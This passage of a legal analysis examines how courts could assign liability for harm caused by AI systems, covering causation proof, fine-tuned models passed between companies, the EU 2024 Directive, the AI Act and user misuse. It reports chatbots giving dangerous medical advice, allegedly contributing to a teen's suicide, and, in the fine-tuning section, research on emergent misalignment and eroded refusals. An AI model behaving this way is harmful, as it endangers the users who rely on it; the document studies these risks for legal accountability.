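The recovered data established what the car had detected, but not what McGee would have done in a car with a different design. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds, so an alert at that distance might have come too late. McGee admitted that if he had been watching the road, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it. One of the claimants' experts accepted that it would be "speculative" to say that, without Autopilot, McGee would not have been holding his phone.

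Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but still allowed the design and warning claims to go to trial. Stempel (2025) reports that she found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, particularly because McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. If he felt able to look away because of that belief, a different design might have kept his eyes on the road. The claimants proposed software to block Autopilot on that road and a camera to check whether he was paying attention. They also argued that the car should have braked automatically for hazards outside its lane.

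In August 2025 the *Benavides* jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, but the driver in that case had been drinking, and the victims in *Benavides* were the first who were not in the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

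Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately, but she ordered the company to pay what the claimants had spent recovering it. A federal judge can only tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that loses data through carelessness therefore risks much less than one that destroys it on purpose, even though the claimant can't use the data in either case.

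Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the missing data. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports the company, arguing that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

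Data from a car can also clear the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### When the claimant has only statistics

The jury in *Benavides* could consider McGee's account of what he had expected the car to do. Often there is no comparable evidence about the injured person. The patient's doctor may be unable to tell whether the patient would have had a stroke anyway. The patient then has to rely on stroke rates among patients who stop and patients who continue.

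The relative risk (RR) is the rate of injury among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If the exposure never prevents an injury that would otherwise have happened, the probability that it caused a particular exposed person's injury is:

(RR − 1) / RR

The table applies this to two hypothetical products. In each case, 100 people would have been injured without the product, and each injury is valued at $1 million.

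| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries with the product | 140 | 250 |
| Injuries the product caused | 40 | 150 |
| Relative risk | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Probability of causation for each person | 29% | 60% |
| People who win under the ordinary standard | None | All 250 |
| Total the company pays under the ordinary standard | $0 | $250 million |
| **Total it would pay under proportional liability** | **$40 million** | **$150 million** |

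With Product A, all 140 people lose, because none can show that the product more likely than not caused their injury. The company pays nothing even though its product injured 40 of them. With Product B, all 250 win, including the 100 who would have been injured anyway. Claimants who rely on this kind of evidence win only when the relative risk exceeds 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), the Ninth Circuit required families who relied on statistical evidence to show that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

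In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, the missing safeguard raised the number of serious injuries from 8 to 20, which is the same relative risk as Product B's. All 20 injured people could meet the standard, although the safeguard would have prevented only 12 of the injuries.

The patient's case is harder because she has to prove more than one uncertain link. Suppose patients who stop their tablets have three times the stroke rate of those who continue, so the probability that stopping caused her stroke is two-thirds. The replays gave a 75 percent probability that the defect produced the advice. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 75 percent of two-thirds, or exactly 50 percent, which is not enough because she must show more than 50 percent. Judges do not normally tell jurors to multiply probabilities like this, but the company's expert might present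 the calculation to them.

The patient's scans and medical history might make a clot from her irregular heartbeat much more or much less likely than the average suggests. If she typed in the conversation that she would stop the tablets that night, the company could hardly argue that she had stopped for some other reason.

For many AI harms, nobody has a reliable relative risk. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is 630,000 people out of 900 million weekly users. We cannot tell from this figure how many of them ChatGPT made ill, because some would have been ill anyway, and people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A company could get better evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves, but outsiders cannot run that experiment.

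### Would proportional liability be better?

Under proportional liability, a claimant is paid a share of her loss equal to the probability of causation. Each person injured while using Product A would get 29 percent of their loss, so the company would pay $40 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. With Product B, it would pay $150 million instead of $250 million.

The total paid would be correct, but it would be divided wrongly among the claimants. The 40 people whom Product A harmed would each lose 71 percent of their compensation, and the other 100 would receive money for injuries the product did not cause. The rule would also allow a great many weak claims. If a chatbot raised the risk of some common illness by 5 percent, everyone who used it and fell ill could claim just under 5 percent of their losses.

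American courts have allowed claims for a lost chance of recovery mainly in medical malpractice. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Many other states now allow such claims, though usually only against healthcare providers.

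The patient could argue that a health chatbot took away her chance of avoiding a stroke, as a careless doctor might. This would help her if the probability that the chatbot caused the stroke was 50 percent or slightly less. But she would have to persuade a court to apply a rule about doctors to a software company.

### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove without splitting the damages according to probability. In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Summers could not prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot, a rule called alternative liability.

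Suppose the clinic's app sends questions to either of two companies' models, and no record shows which one answered the patient. If both models are defective and both companies are in court, her position is very close to Summers's. If only one model is defective, the rule does not fit, because one of the two companies has done nothing wrong. The rule also would not help her prove that she would have avoided the stroke if she had kept taking the tablets. Summers did not have that problem, because both hunters' guns could obviously injure an eye.

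*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended the idea to a whole market. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and many years later she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together represented a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

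Dividing damages by market share works for the drug DES because the companies made it to the same formula, so each company's share of sales roughly matched its share of the harm. Rival AI models differ in how dangerous they are. If two chatbots had equal numbers of users but one encouraged self-harm ten times as often, dividing the damages equally would make the safer chatbot's developer pay for far more harm than it caused.

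Market-share liability would fit better if many companies hosted identical copies of one open-weight model. A victim of a scam written by the model might be unable to discover which host the scammer had used, but every host would have supplied the same weights. The fit would still be imperfect because the scammer might have run the model on his own computer, and hosts may add different safeguards. The victim also wouldn't need *Sindell* if the hosts' logs could identify the source, as they often could for a recent conversation.

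### Warnings, overdoses and a missing lifeguard

In warning cases, a claimant must prove that she would have behaved differently if the company had warned her. Under the heeding presumption, many courts assume that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the company provides evidence that she would not have. This would help the patient if she argued that the app should have warned her never to stop a medicine on the chatbot's advice. The company would reply that she had already ignored the app's general notice. She could answer that a general notice is easier to overlook than a specific one.

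The presumption would also support the failure-to-warn claim by Adam Raine's parents, but they would still have to prove that monitoring or stopping his use of ChatGPT would have saved his life.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is closer to the patient's difficulty with the model itself. A naval hospital prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of the drug Danocrine, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. Her experts could testify that the drug had probably caused the disease, but it was harder to prove that the overdose, and not the drug at a normal dose, was to blame. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

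If a fine-tuner carelessly fails to test a health model on questions about stopping medicines, the model is more likely to give dangerous answers to them. A patient harmed by such an answer can ask the court to let the jury infer that the missing tests caused the injury. The jury does not have to agree, and Ramakrishnan notes that other courts may be less generous to claimants than Calabresi. The inference also helps much less when the claimant's own behaviour or illness could also explain the injury, as in many suicide cases.

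In some cases, courts have gone further and shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool with no witnesses. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and the motel had done neither. The Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that this failure had not caused the deaths. It reasoned that a lifeguard would have protected the two swimmers and could also have testified about how they drowned.

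The same reasoning could apply to a company that carelessly fails to keep logs of a health chatbot's advice. The logs would have helped the company notice dangerous answers before they hurt anyone, and would also have been the patient's best evidence. This argument seems more promising for her than *Summers* or *Sindell*, because it places the burden on the company whose carelessness made the facts hard to establish. But a court would first have to recognise a duty to keep logs. The European Union's 2024 Directive instead uses disclosure orders and presumptions of causation.

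### Would courts be less lenient under strict liability?

*Zuchowicz* and *Haft* both depended on proof that the defendant had been negligent. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason for caution about replacing negligence with strict liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, sees the need to link negligence to the injury as an obstacle that the law should remove.

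If the patient proves that the fine-tuner skipped safety tests that a reasonable company would have run, she still has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem, that the fine-tuner would then have corrected or withheld the model, and that this would have prevented the advice. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this connection difficult to prove. He proposes making developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause.

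Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often helped claimants who have trouble proving causation. In a 1962 case he cites, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member who had fallen overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. A search might well have failed, but the court awarded full damages. He explains that juries usually decide negligence and causation in a single verdict, so a judge can let a case with weak evidence of causation go to trial if the evidence of negligence is strong.

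Ramakrishnan expects that if negligence became irrelevant, judges might still consider it without saying so. Or they might become stricter about causation and dismiss more cases, although he calls this possibility speculative.

The history of product liability gives some reason to doubt that courts are less willing to relax proof of causation under strict liability than in negligence. The heeding presumption grew out of the official commentary on section 402A. Sindell relied on strict liability as well as negligence, and so did many people with cancers caused by asbestos. Ramakrishnan notes that courts radically relaxed the proof of causation for these asbestos claimants. A judge can be as sympathetic to someone injured by a clearly defective product as to someone injured by a careless company. Ramakrishnan accepts that design and warning defects are close enough to negligence to have this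 effect.

His concern therefore applies mainly to rules like Weil's, under which the claimant would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Such a rule would help the patient because she could leave out the missing tests and the alternative training, and prove only that the model gave her the advice and that following it caused her stroke. But if the medical evidence was evenly balanced, she would have no proof of wrongdoing to persuade the judge to be lenient.

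Strict product liability eases the claimant's burden less than Weil's rule does, because she must still prove that the defect led to the advice. Adding a negligence claim would let her show the jury what the fine-tuner knew and which tests it skipped. If she sued only in strict liability, the fine-tuner might ask the judge to exclude that evidence as irrelevant.

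## Who is liable when another company has fine-tuned the model?

Under strict product liability, a company is liable for any defect that existed when it supplied the product, even if somebody else introduced the defect, but normally not for one that arose later. In the chatbot case, the patient can sue all three companies over a defect in the base model, but normally only the fine-tuner and the deployer over a defect that fine-tuning introduced.

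A court can usually work out when a bottle cracked, but it would find it much harder to say when a defect arose in a model if fine-tuning on medical conversations weakened a safeguard the developer had built into the base model.

### The product as it left the developer

Section 402A applies only if the product "is expected to and does reach the user or consumer without substantial change", but not every later change frees the seller from liability. In an official comment's example, a seller of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic cannot expect to escape liability just because the buyer roasts them. A maker of pig iron, which has many uses, is less likely to be liable if the iron proves unsuitable for a child's tricycle. Under the comment, liability depends on whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger has shifted to the company that makes the changes.

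A foundation model has too many uses for its developer to test them all. But if the model learned something false about anticoagulants from its original training data, fine-tuning on other medical subjects may leave the error in place.

American courts differ on whether a manufacturer is liable after someone else alters its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of such a change.

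California's rule is better for claimants. Under jury instruction CACI No. 1245, a defendant that blames the harm on a modification must prove that the modification was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service could hardly prove that fine-tuning in general was unforeseeable.

### Component suppliers and the chain of distribution

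The developer might argue that it supplied only a component. Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into the design of a product, and the integration made the product defective. Broader liability would require a company that makes valves to become an expert in every machine that contains one.

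If the base model's output includes advice to stop taking anticoagulants no matter which company deploys it, the base model is a defective component. If its answers to such questions were safe before another company fine-tuned it for medical use, the patient may have to prove that the base model's developer took part in designing the health product, perhaps by showing that its engineers chose the training settings. Selling access to the model and publishing general instructions would probably not be enough.

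Companies further down the chain have fewer defenses. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), a man lost control of a Ford he had bought about six weeks earlier and blamed the brakes. The Supreme Court of California held that the dealer could be strictly liable although it had not built the car. Ford could not escape liability by blaming a supplier's component or something its dealer had failed to do before delivery. Similarly, the deployer could be liable for a defective model it could not inspect.

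Some states protect companies that only resell a product. Texas generally does, unless the seller helped design the product or altered it, and this led to the injury. The deployer wrote the chatbot's system prompt and built the app around it, so it would struggle to argue that it was only a reseller.

### Harmless training data and less safe models

These rules depend on a court being able to tell the developer's defect from the fine-tuner's. Recent experiments make that doubtful, because they show that fine-tuning can change behaviour the fine-tuner did not intend to change.

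In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The amount of training seems to matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, but stopping at step 8 avoided this and preserved their performance on the task. Where stopping early did reduce performance, models that had made 75 to 87 percent of the progress on the task were still aligned.

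Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is ordinary medical text rather than something as unusual as insecure code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on harmless medical questions and answers. Afterwards, 33 to 38 percent of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded in three safety tests.

Comparing a base model with its medical version isolates the effect of fine-tuning better. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 after medical fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter model's score fell further, from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also compares an 8-billion-parameter model with a medical version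 of the same size and structure. The medical version did worse on every safety measure, and one of its failure rates was 0.294, up from 0.211.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. These medical experiments all measure replies to test questions, and most use fairly small models, so they can't show how many patients a particular chatbot would injure. But they are enough to show that a company that fine-tunes a model cannot assume the base model's safety tests still apply.

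Fine-tuning by another company makes responsibility hard to divide. In a hypothetical case, a patient's expert asks the developer's model and a rival's model the patient's question 10,000 times, before and after identical medical fine-tuning.

| Base model | Dangerous answers before fine-tuning | Dangerous answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 10 | 40 |
| A rival's | 10 | 12 |

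Of the 40 dangerous answers, 30 (75 percent) would not have occurred without the fine-tuning, and 28 (70 percent) would not have occurred if the fine-tuner had started with the rival's model. The patient can therefore show that the fine-tuning and the choice of base model were each probably a cause of the advice she received. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most of the dangerous answers needed both.

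She can therefore answer the developer's argument about substantial change by saying that the defect was how easily the model could lose its safeguards, and that this weakness was present when the developer supplied it. The rival's model is evidence that a sturdier design was feasible. Against the fine-tuner, she can point to methods that weaken the safeguards less, such as stopping the training earlier. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a fine-tuning method that better preserves a model's refusal of harmful requests. If such methods were available and inexpensive at the time of training, the fine-tuner would struggle to defend not using them.

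### Who is a manufacturer under the 2024 Directive?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats as a manufacturer anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The fine-tuner and the deployer are therefore probably each manufacturers. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day.

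Article 8 adds a rule for people who modify products. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. If product safety law defines what counts as substantial, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
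- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Turning a general assistant into a medical adviser would often meet both, unless the developer's risk assessment had already covered medical uses. A modifier can still escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who puts a new engine in an old van may be able to prove this about the brakes, but a fine-tuner cannot easily prove it about a neural network, because training on one subject can change answers on another. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be a test showing that the base model gave the dangerous advice just as often.

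The developer's liability depends mostly on article 11 of the Directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. In the United States, the claimant normally has to prove that the defect already existed at that point. The Directive thus puts the burden of persuasion about timing on the developer, which will usually have the original version of the model to test.

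A company loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to another company's modification, or if it can supply updates. According to the Directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making a connection technically possible or failing to forbid it.

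If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the injured person can claim against the maker of either. The component's maker has a defence if it proves that the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it. A developer could use this defence if the fine-tuner's instructions caused the problem, but the defence would be less convincing if the developer's model was unusually fragile.

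The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects and the original developer is not. Under the recitals, software released free of charge still counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that users can freely modify and redistribute, so a developer that publishes its model's weights but keeps the training code and data secret, or restricts what people may do with the model, may not qualify for the exclusion.

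### The AI Act's one-third test

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they cause harm, has a different test for when a company that changes a model becomes responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

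Very little fine-tuning uses close to a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Computing power is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion words and the fine-tuner used 150 million, fine-tuning took about one hundred-thousandth of the original computing power. To reach a third, the fine-tuner would need 5 trillion words of medical conversations. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepts that companies that fine-tune models will become providers only in exceptional cases.

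Neither a developer nor a fine-tuner should expect this test to help it in a liability case. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission specifies that they do not apply to liability law. The test also measures the size of the training run rather than its danger, and the experiments with insecure code and medical data show that a short run can make a model much less safe. A modification could therefore fall far below the one-third mark and still be substantial under the 2024 Directive.

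High-risk AI systems, such as those used in some medical devices, have a separate test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, explains that the test compares the changed system with the one the provider originally assessed. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without further training if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. For example, a firm that uses a chatbot's API to build a tool for ranking job applicants would be responsible for the tool. The test for modified systems may well matter in liability cases, because the 2024 Directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from product safety law where possible. But in May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

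### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers all three companies in the chatbot case. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of the bill, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

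Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The fine-tuner cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that the developer's base model was unsafe. Yao notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility. The patient must still prove a defect or negligence. The law probably changes little in strict product liability, where a product's unexpected behaviour was already a weak defence.

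### Dividing the damages

Suppose the patient proves a defect that was already in the base model. Her losses are $600,000 in medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The jury finds the developer 30 percent responsible, the fine-tuner 50 percent and the deployer 20 percent. The fine-tuner is bankrupt.

In California, strict product liability also protects an injured person when one of the responsible companies is bankrupt, because companies that supplied the same defective product are each liable for the whole injury. Suppose a woman has $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 in noneconomic damages, such as pain and suffering, and the company that fine-tuned the model is half at fault but bankrupt. Under strict liability, she can collect the full $1 million from the developer or the deployer. In a negligence claim, she could still collect the $600,000 from either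 of them, but each would owe only its own share of the $400,000. She would lose the fine-tuner's $200,000 share and receive $800,000. Other states divide damages differently, and some make each company pay only its own share of everything.

The 2024 Directive also makes every liable company answerable to the injured person for the full amount, and no contract between the companies can reduce what she receives. A company that has paid can seek repayment from the others, unless it builds a small software maker's product into its own and has agreed not to seek repayment from that maker. If the fine-tuner were a start-up with such an agreement, the deployer could have to pay for the harm without being able to recover the money from the fine-tuner.

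Hilbert would divide liability between the companies according to how specific each one's intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. The developer would be liable for the model's basic tendencies and known failures, and the deployer for choices such as its system prompt and audience. This approach would work well if the deployer had written a careless prompt. It offers less guidance when fine-tuning on harmless medical data has weakened a safeguard, because no company intended that. Hilbert lists the division of liability among many companies as a gap in the law.

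### The chatbot case in three variants

How the fine-tuner obtained the model, and who can change it, affects what each company can prove.

| Variant | What the developer could try to prove | What the fine-tuner could try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the fine-tuning | The fine-tuner's data or instructions caused the defect | The base model lost its safeguards too easily |
| The fine-tuner downloads an open-weight model | The defect arose after the download, or the release was not commercial | The base model already gave the dangerous advice |
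| The developer updates the model without notice | The previous version gave the same advice | The model was safe until the update |

In all three variants, the patient can also sue the deployer, because it sold the finished chatbot. Blaming the model would not defeat her claim, though it would help the deployer recover money from the other companies. Under the Directive, the clinic might count as a distributor. If so, it would be liable only if no responsible company in the European Union could be identified and the clinic failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

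In hosted fine-tuning, the fine-tuner uploads its medical conversations, and the developer's servers train the model and keep the new weights. The developer can hardly argue that the product changed after leaving its hands, since it made the change itself. A better argument is that it followed a customer's order, like a factory that makes a part to someone else's design. The patient could reply that the customer chose the data but the developer chose the training method, and could have repeated its safety tests before putting the new version into use. Under the Directive, the modification was within the developer's control, so the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later, though it could still blame the fine-tuner's instructions.

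When the fine-tuner downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own computers, the developer does not know what the fine-tuner is doing and cannot stop it. The developer's argument that the fine-tuner substantially changed the model is therefore at its strongest. The patient's best claim may be that the developer should have warned that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards, which researchers have documented repeatedly. But a specialist company may already know this, and the developer could argue that a warning would have made no difference.

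In this variant, the Directive does not settle whether an open licence keeps later modifications within the developer's control. A typical open licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model, which could count as authorising the modification. That would be a strange result, because the developer has less power over a downloaded model than over almost any other product. A court might instead require the developer's consent to a particular company's modification. If the release was non-commercial and met the conditions for open-source software, the question would not arise, and the patient would have to claim against the fine-tuner and the deployer.

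Suppose the developer hosts the fine-tuned model and, without notice, moves the fine-tuner's training onto a newer base model while keeping the product's name. The new version is more accurate overall but more likely to tell patients to stop taking their tablets. CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital, where an update makes one system's risk scores more accurate but disrupts a second system that uses them to decide when to raise an alarm.

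The developer has the weakest defence here, because it changed the model and supplied the updated version. A negligence claim against the fine-tuner might fail if the fine-tuner had tested the old version properly and had no reason to suspect that the model had changed, although the patient could argue that a careful company would have kept testing. Under strict liability, however, a court could treat the updated model as a new, defective product that the fine-tuner supplied.

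The Directive leads to much the same result. Its recitals give the example of a smart television sold with another company's video application. The television's manufacturer remains liable if the application becomes defective after the sale. If the fine-tuner's contract lets the developer change the model at any time, the fine-tuner has probably consented to the update. It would then have to compensate the patient before trying to recover the money from the developer.

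## What if the user misused the system or a person committed the harmful act?

The companies behind the health chatbot can blame the patient as well as each other. The app's notice told her that the chatbot did not replace medical advice, and she stopped taking her tablets without calling the clinic. Blaming a person is a stronger argument in cases of suicide or murder, where someone deliberately carried out the final act. In a strict liability claim, a company can use the conduct of a user or a third person in three ways, each with its own test of foreseeability.

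| Argument | Question about foreseeability | Result if the company succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Could the company have foreseen this way of using the product? | Usually no liability |
| Comparative fault | Should the injured person have foreseen the danger to herself? | Lower damages |
| Intervening act | Could the company have foreseen this kind of crime, suicide or other act? | No liability |

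### Misuse and the terms of use

A manufacturer must design its product for the ways people can be expected to use it, including some careless ones. In *Cronin*, a case about a bread truck, the Supreme Court of California held that vehicle makers must take collisions into account. If the misuse is more extreme, the product may not be defective at all. In an example from the Third Restatement, a man climbs onto the back of a chair to reach a high shelf and the chair breaks. The manufacturer did not have to build a chair that was safe to climb.

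In California, extreme misuse is also a separate defence, and the company must prove it under the same test as an extraordinary modification. The fine-tuner is unlikely to prove that the patient's use was unforeseeable, since she asked a health chatbot about her health. It would have a better case if she had asked about her dog's tablets and then applied the answer to herself.

Foreseeability is harder to judge for a general-purpose chatbot. Ramakrishnan notes that the developer of a narrow model, such as one that only drives cars, can anticipate most of the ways people might misuse it, while a foundation model can be misused in a vast number of ways. The outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the misuse. A developer may not foresee that a particular person will use its chatbot to plan a particular crime, but it can expect some of its many millions of users to be suicidal, delusional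 or violent.

Companies forbid many harmful uses in their terms of use. Forbidding a use does not make it unforeseeable, and a ban on a specific use suggests that the company foresaw it. Companies also cannot simply use these terms to disclaim liability for physical injury. The court in *Henningsen* refused to enforce Chrysler's fine-print disclaimer, and the Third Restatement bars sellers of new products from using disclaimers to defeat claims for injuries to people.

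### Comparative fault

Under section 402A, a claimant who carelessly failed to discover a defect could still recover in full, but one who knew of the danger and unreasonably went ahead recovered nothing. The Supreme Court of California replaced this all-or-nothing rule in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly's car hit a metal fence beside a freeway, a door opened, and the impact threw him out and killed him. His family blamed the door latch. General Motors had evidence that he was drunk and had neither worn his harness nor locked the door. The court held that juries should reduce the damages by the claimant's share of the fault. Justice Stanley Mosk objected in dissent that this brought negligence back into strict liability.

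Suppose the patient's losses come to $1 million, and the jury finds her 20 percent at fault for not calling the clinic. She receives:

$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.20) = $800,000

If the jury assigned her 60 percent of the fault, she would still receive $400,000 in California but nothing in Florida, where a 2023 law bars claimants who are more than 50 percent at fault, including in product liability cases. At exactly 50 percent, she would receive $500,000 in either state.

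The company has to prove the claimant's fault, and states differ on what counts as fault. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the Supreme Court of Texas held that a consumer has no duty to discover a defect or guard against one, though juries can treat other kinds of carelessness as fault. Under that rule, the patient would not be at fault merely for believing the chatbot, but she might be if she had ignored a nurse who phoned that week to tell her to keep taking the tablets.

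### When a crime or a suicide ends liability

A company can also accept that its product contributed to the harm but argue that a later act was a superseding cause, meaning one so independent that the law holds only the later actor responsible. Under California's standard jury instruction on criminal acts, written for negligence cases, the defendant must prove that someone committed an intentional wrong or a crime. It must also prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that another person would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit "this type of act".

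The second condition exists because a crime cannot excuse a company if the risk of that crime is what made its product or conduct dangerous. In *Klages v. General Ordnance Equipment Corp* (1976), a motel clerk sprayed a robber with a chemical weapon sold for self-defence. The spray failed to stop the robber, who shot the clerk and blinded him in one eye. A Pennsylvania appeals court held the manufacturer liable because the product's whole purpose was to stop criminals.

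A company can also be liable when its words lead someone else to cause harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld a negligence verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. It also rejected the station's free-speech defence.

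Courts are less willing to hold a company liable for selling an ordinary product that someone else used to commit a crime. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that had made fertiliser allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause. A chatbot that explains ordinary chemistry to someone who later commits a crime resembles the fertiliser. One that urges an angry user to take revenge is closer to the radio contest, though the station broadcast one message to everyone, while the chatbot adapts its replies to each user.

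Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that ended the liability of anyone who had merely been careless. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals decision, recognised an exception where the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), a surgeon began having seizures after a car accident and killed himself seven months later. New York's highest court held that a jury could find the other driver responsible. Hospitals and jails can also be liable for failing to prevent suicides, because they have a duty to protect the people in their care.

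A family suing a chatbot company over a suicide could argue that the conversations produced the suicidal impulse, which would require psychiatric evidence about the person's state of mind. Or it could argue that suicide was the danger the chatbot's safeguards were supposed to prevent. The second argument is easier to prove but less established, because a chatbot company has not taken anyone into its care as a hospital does.

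### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI has used nearly all of these arguments against the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer, the company called his death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he began using it.

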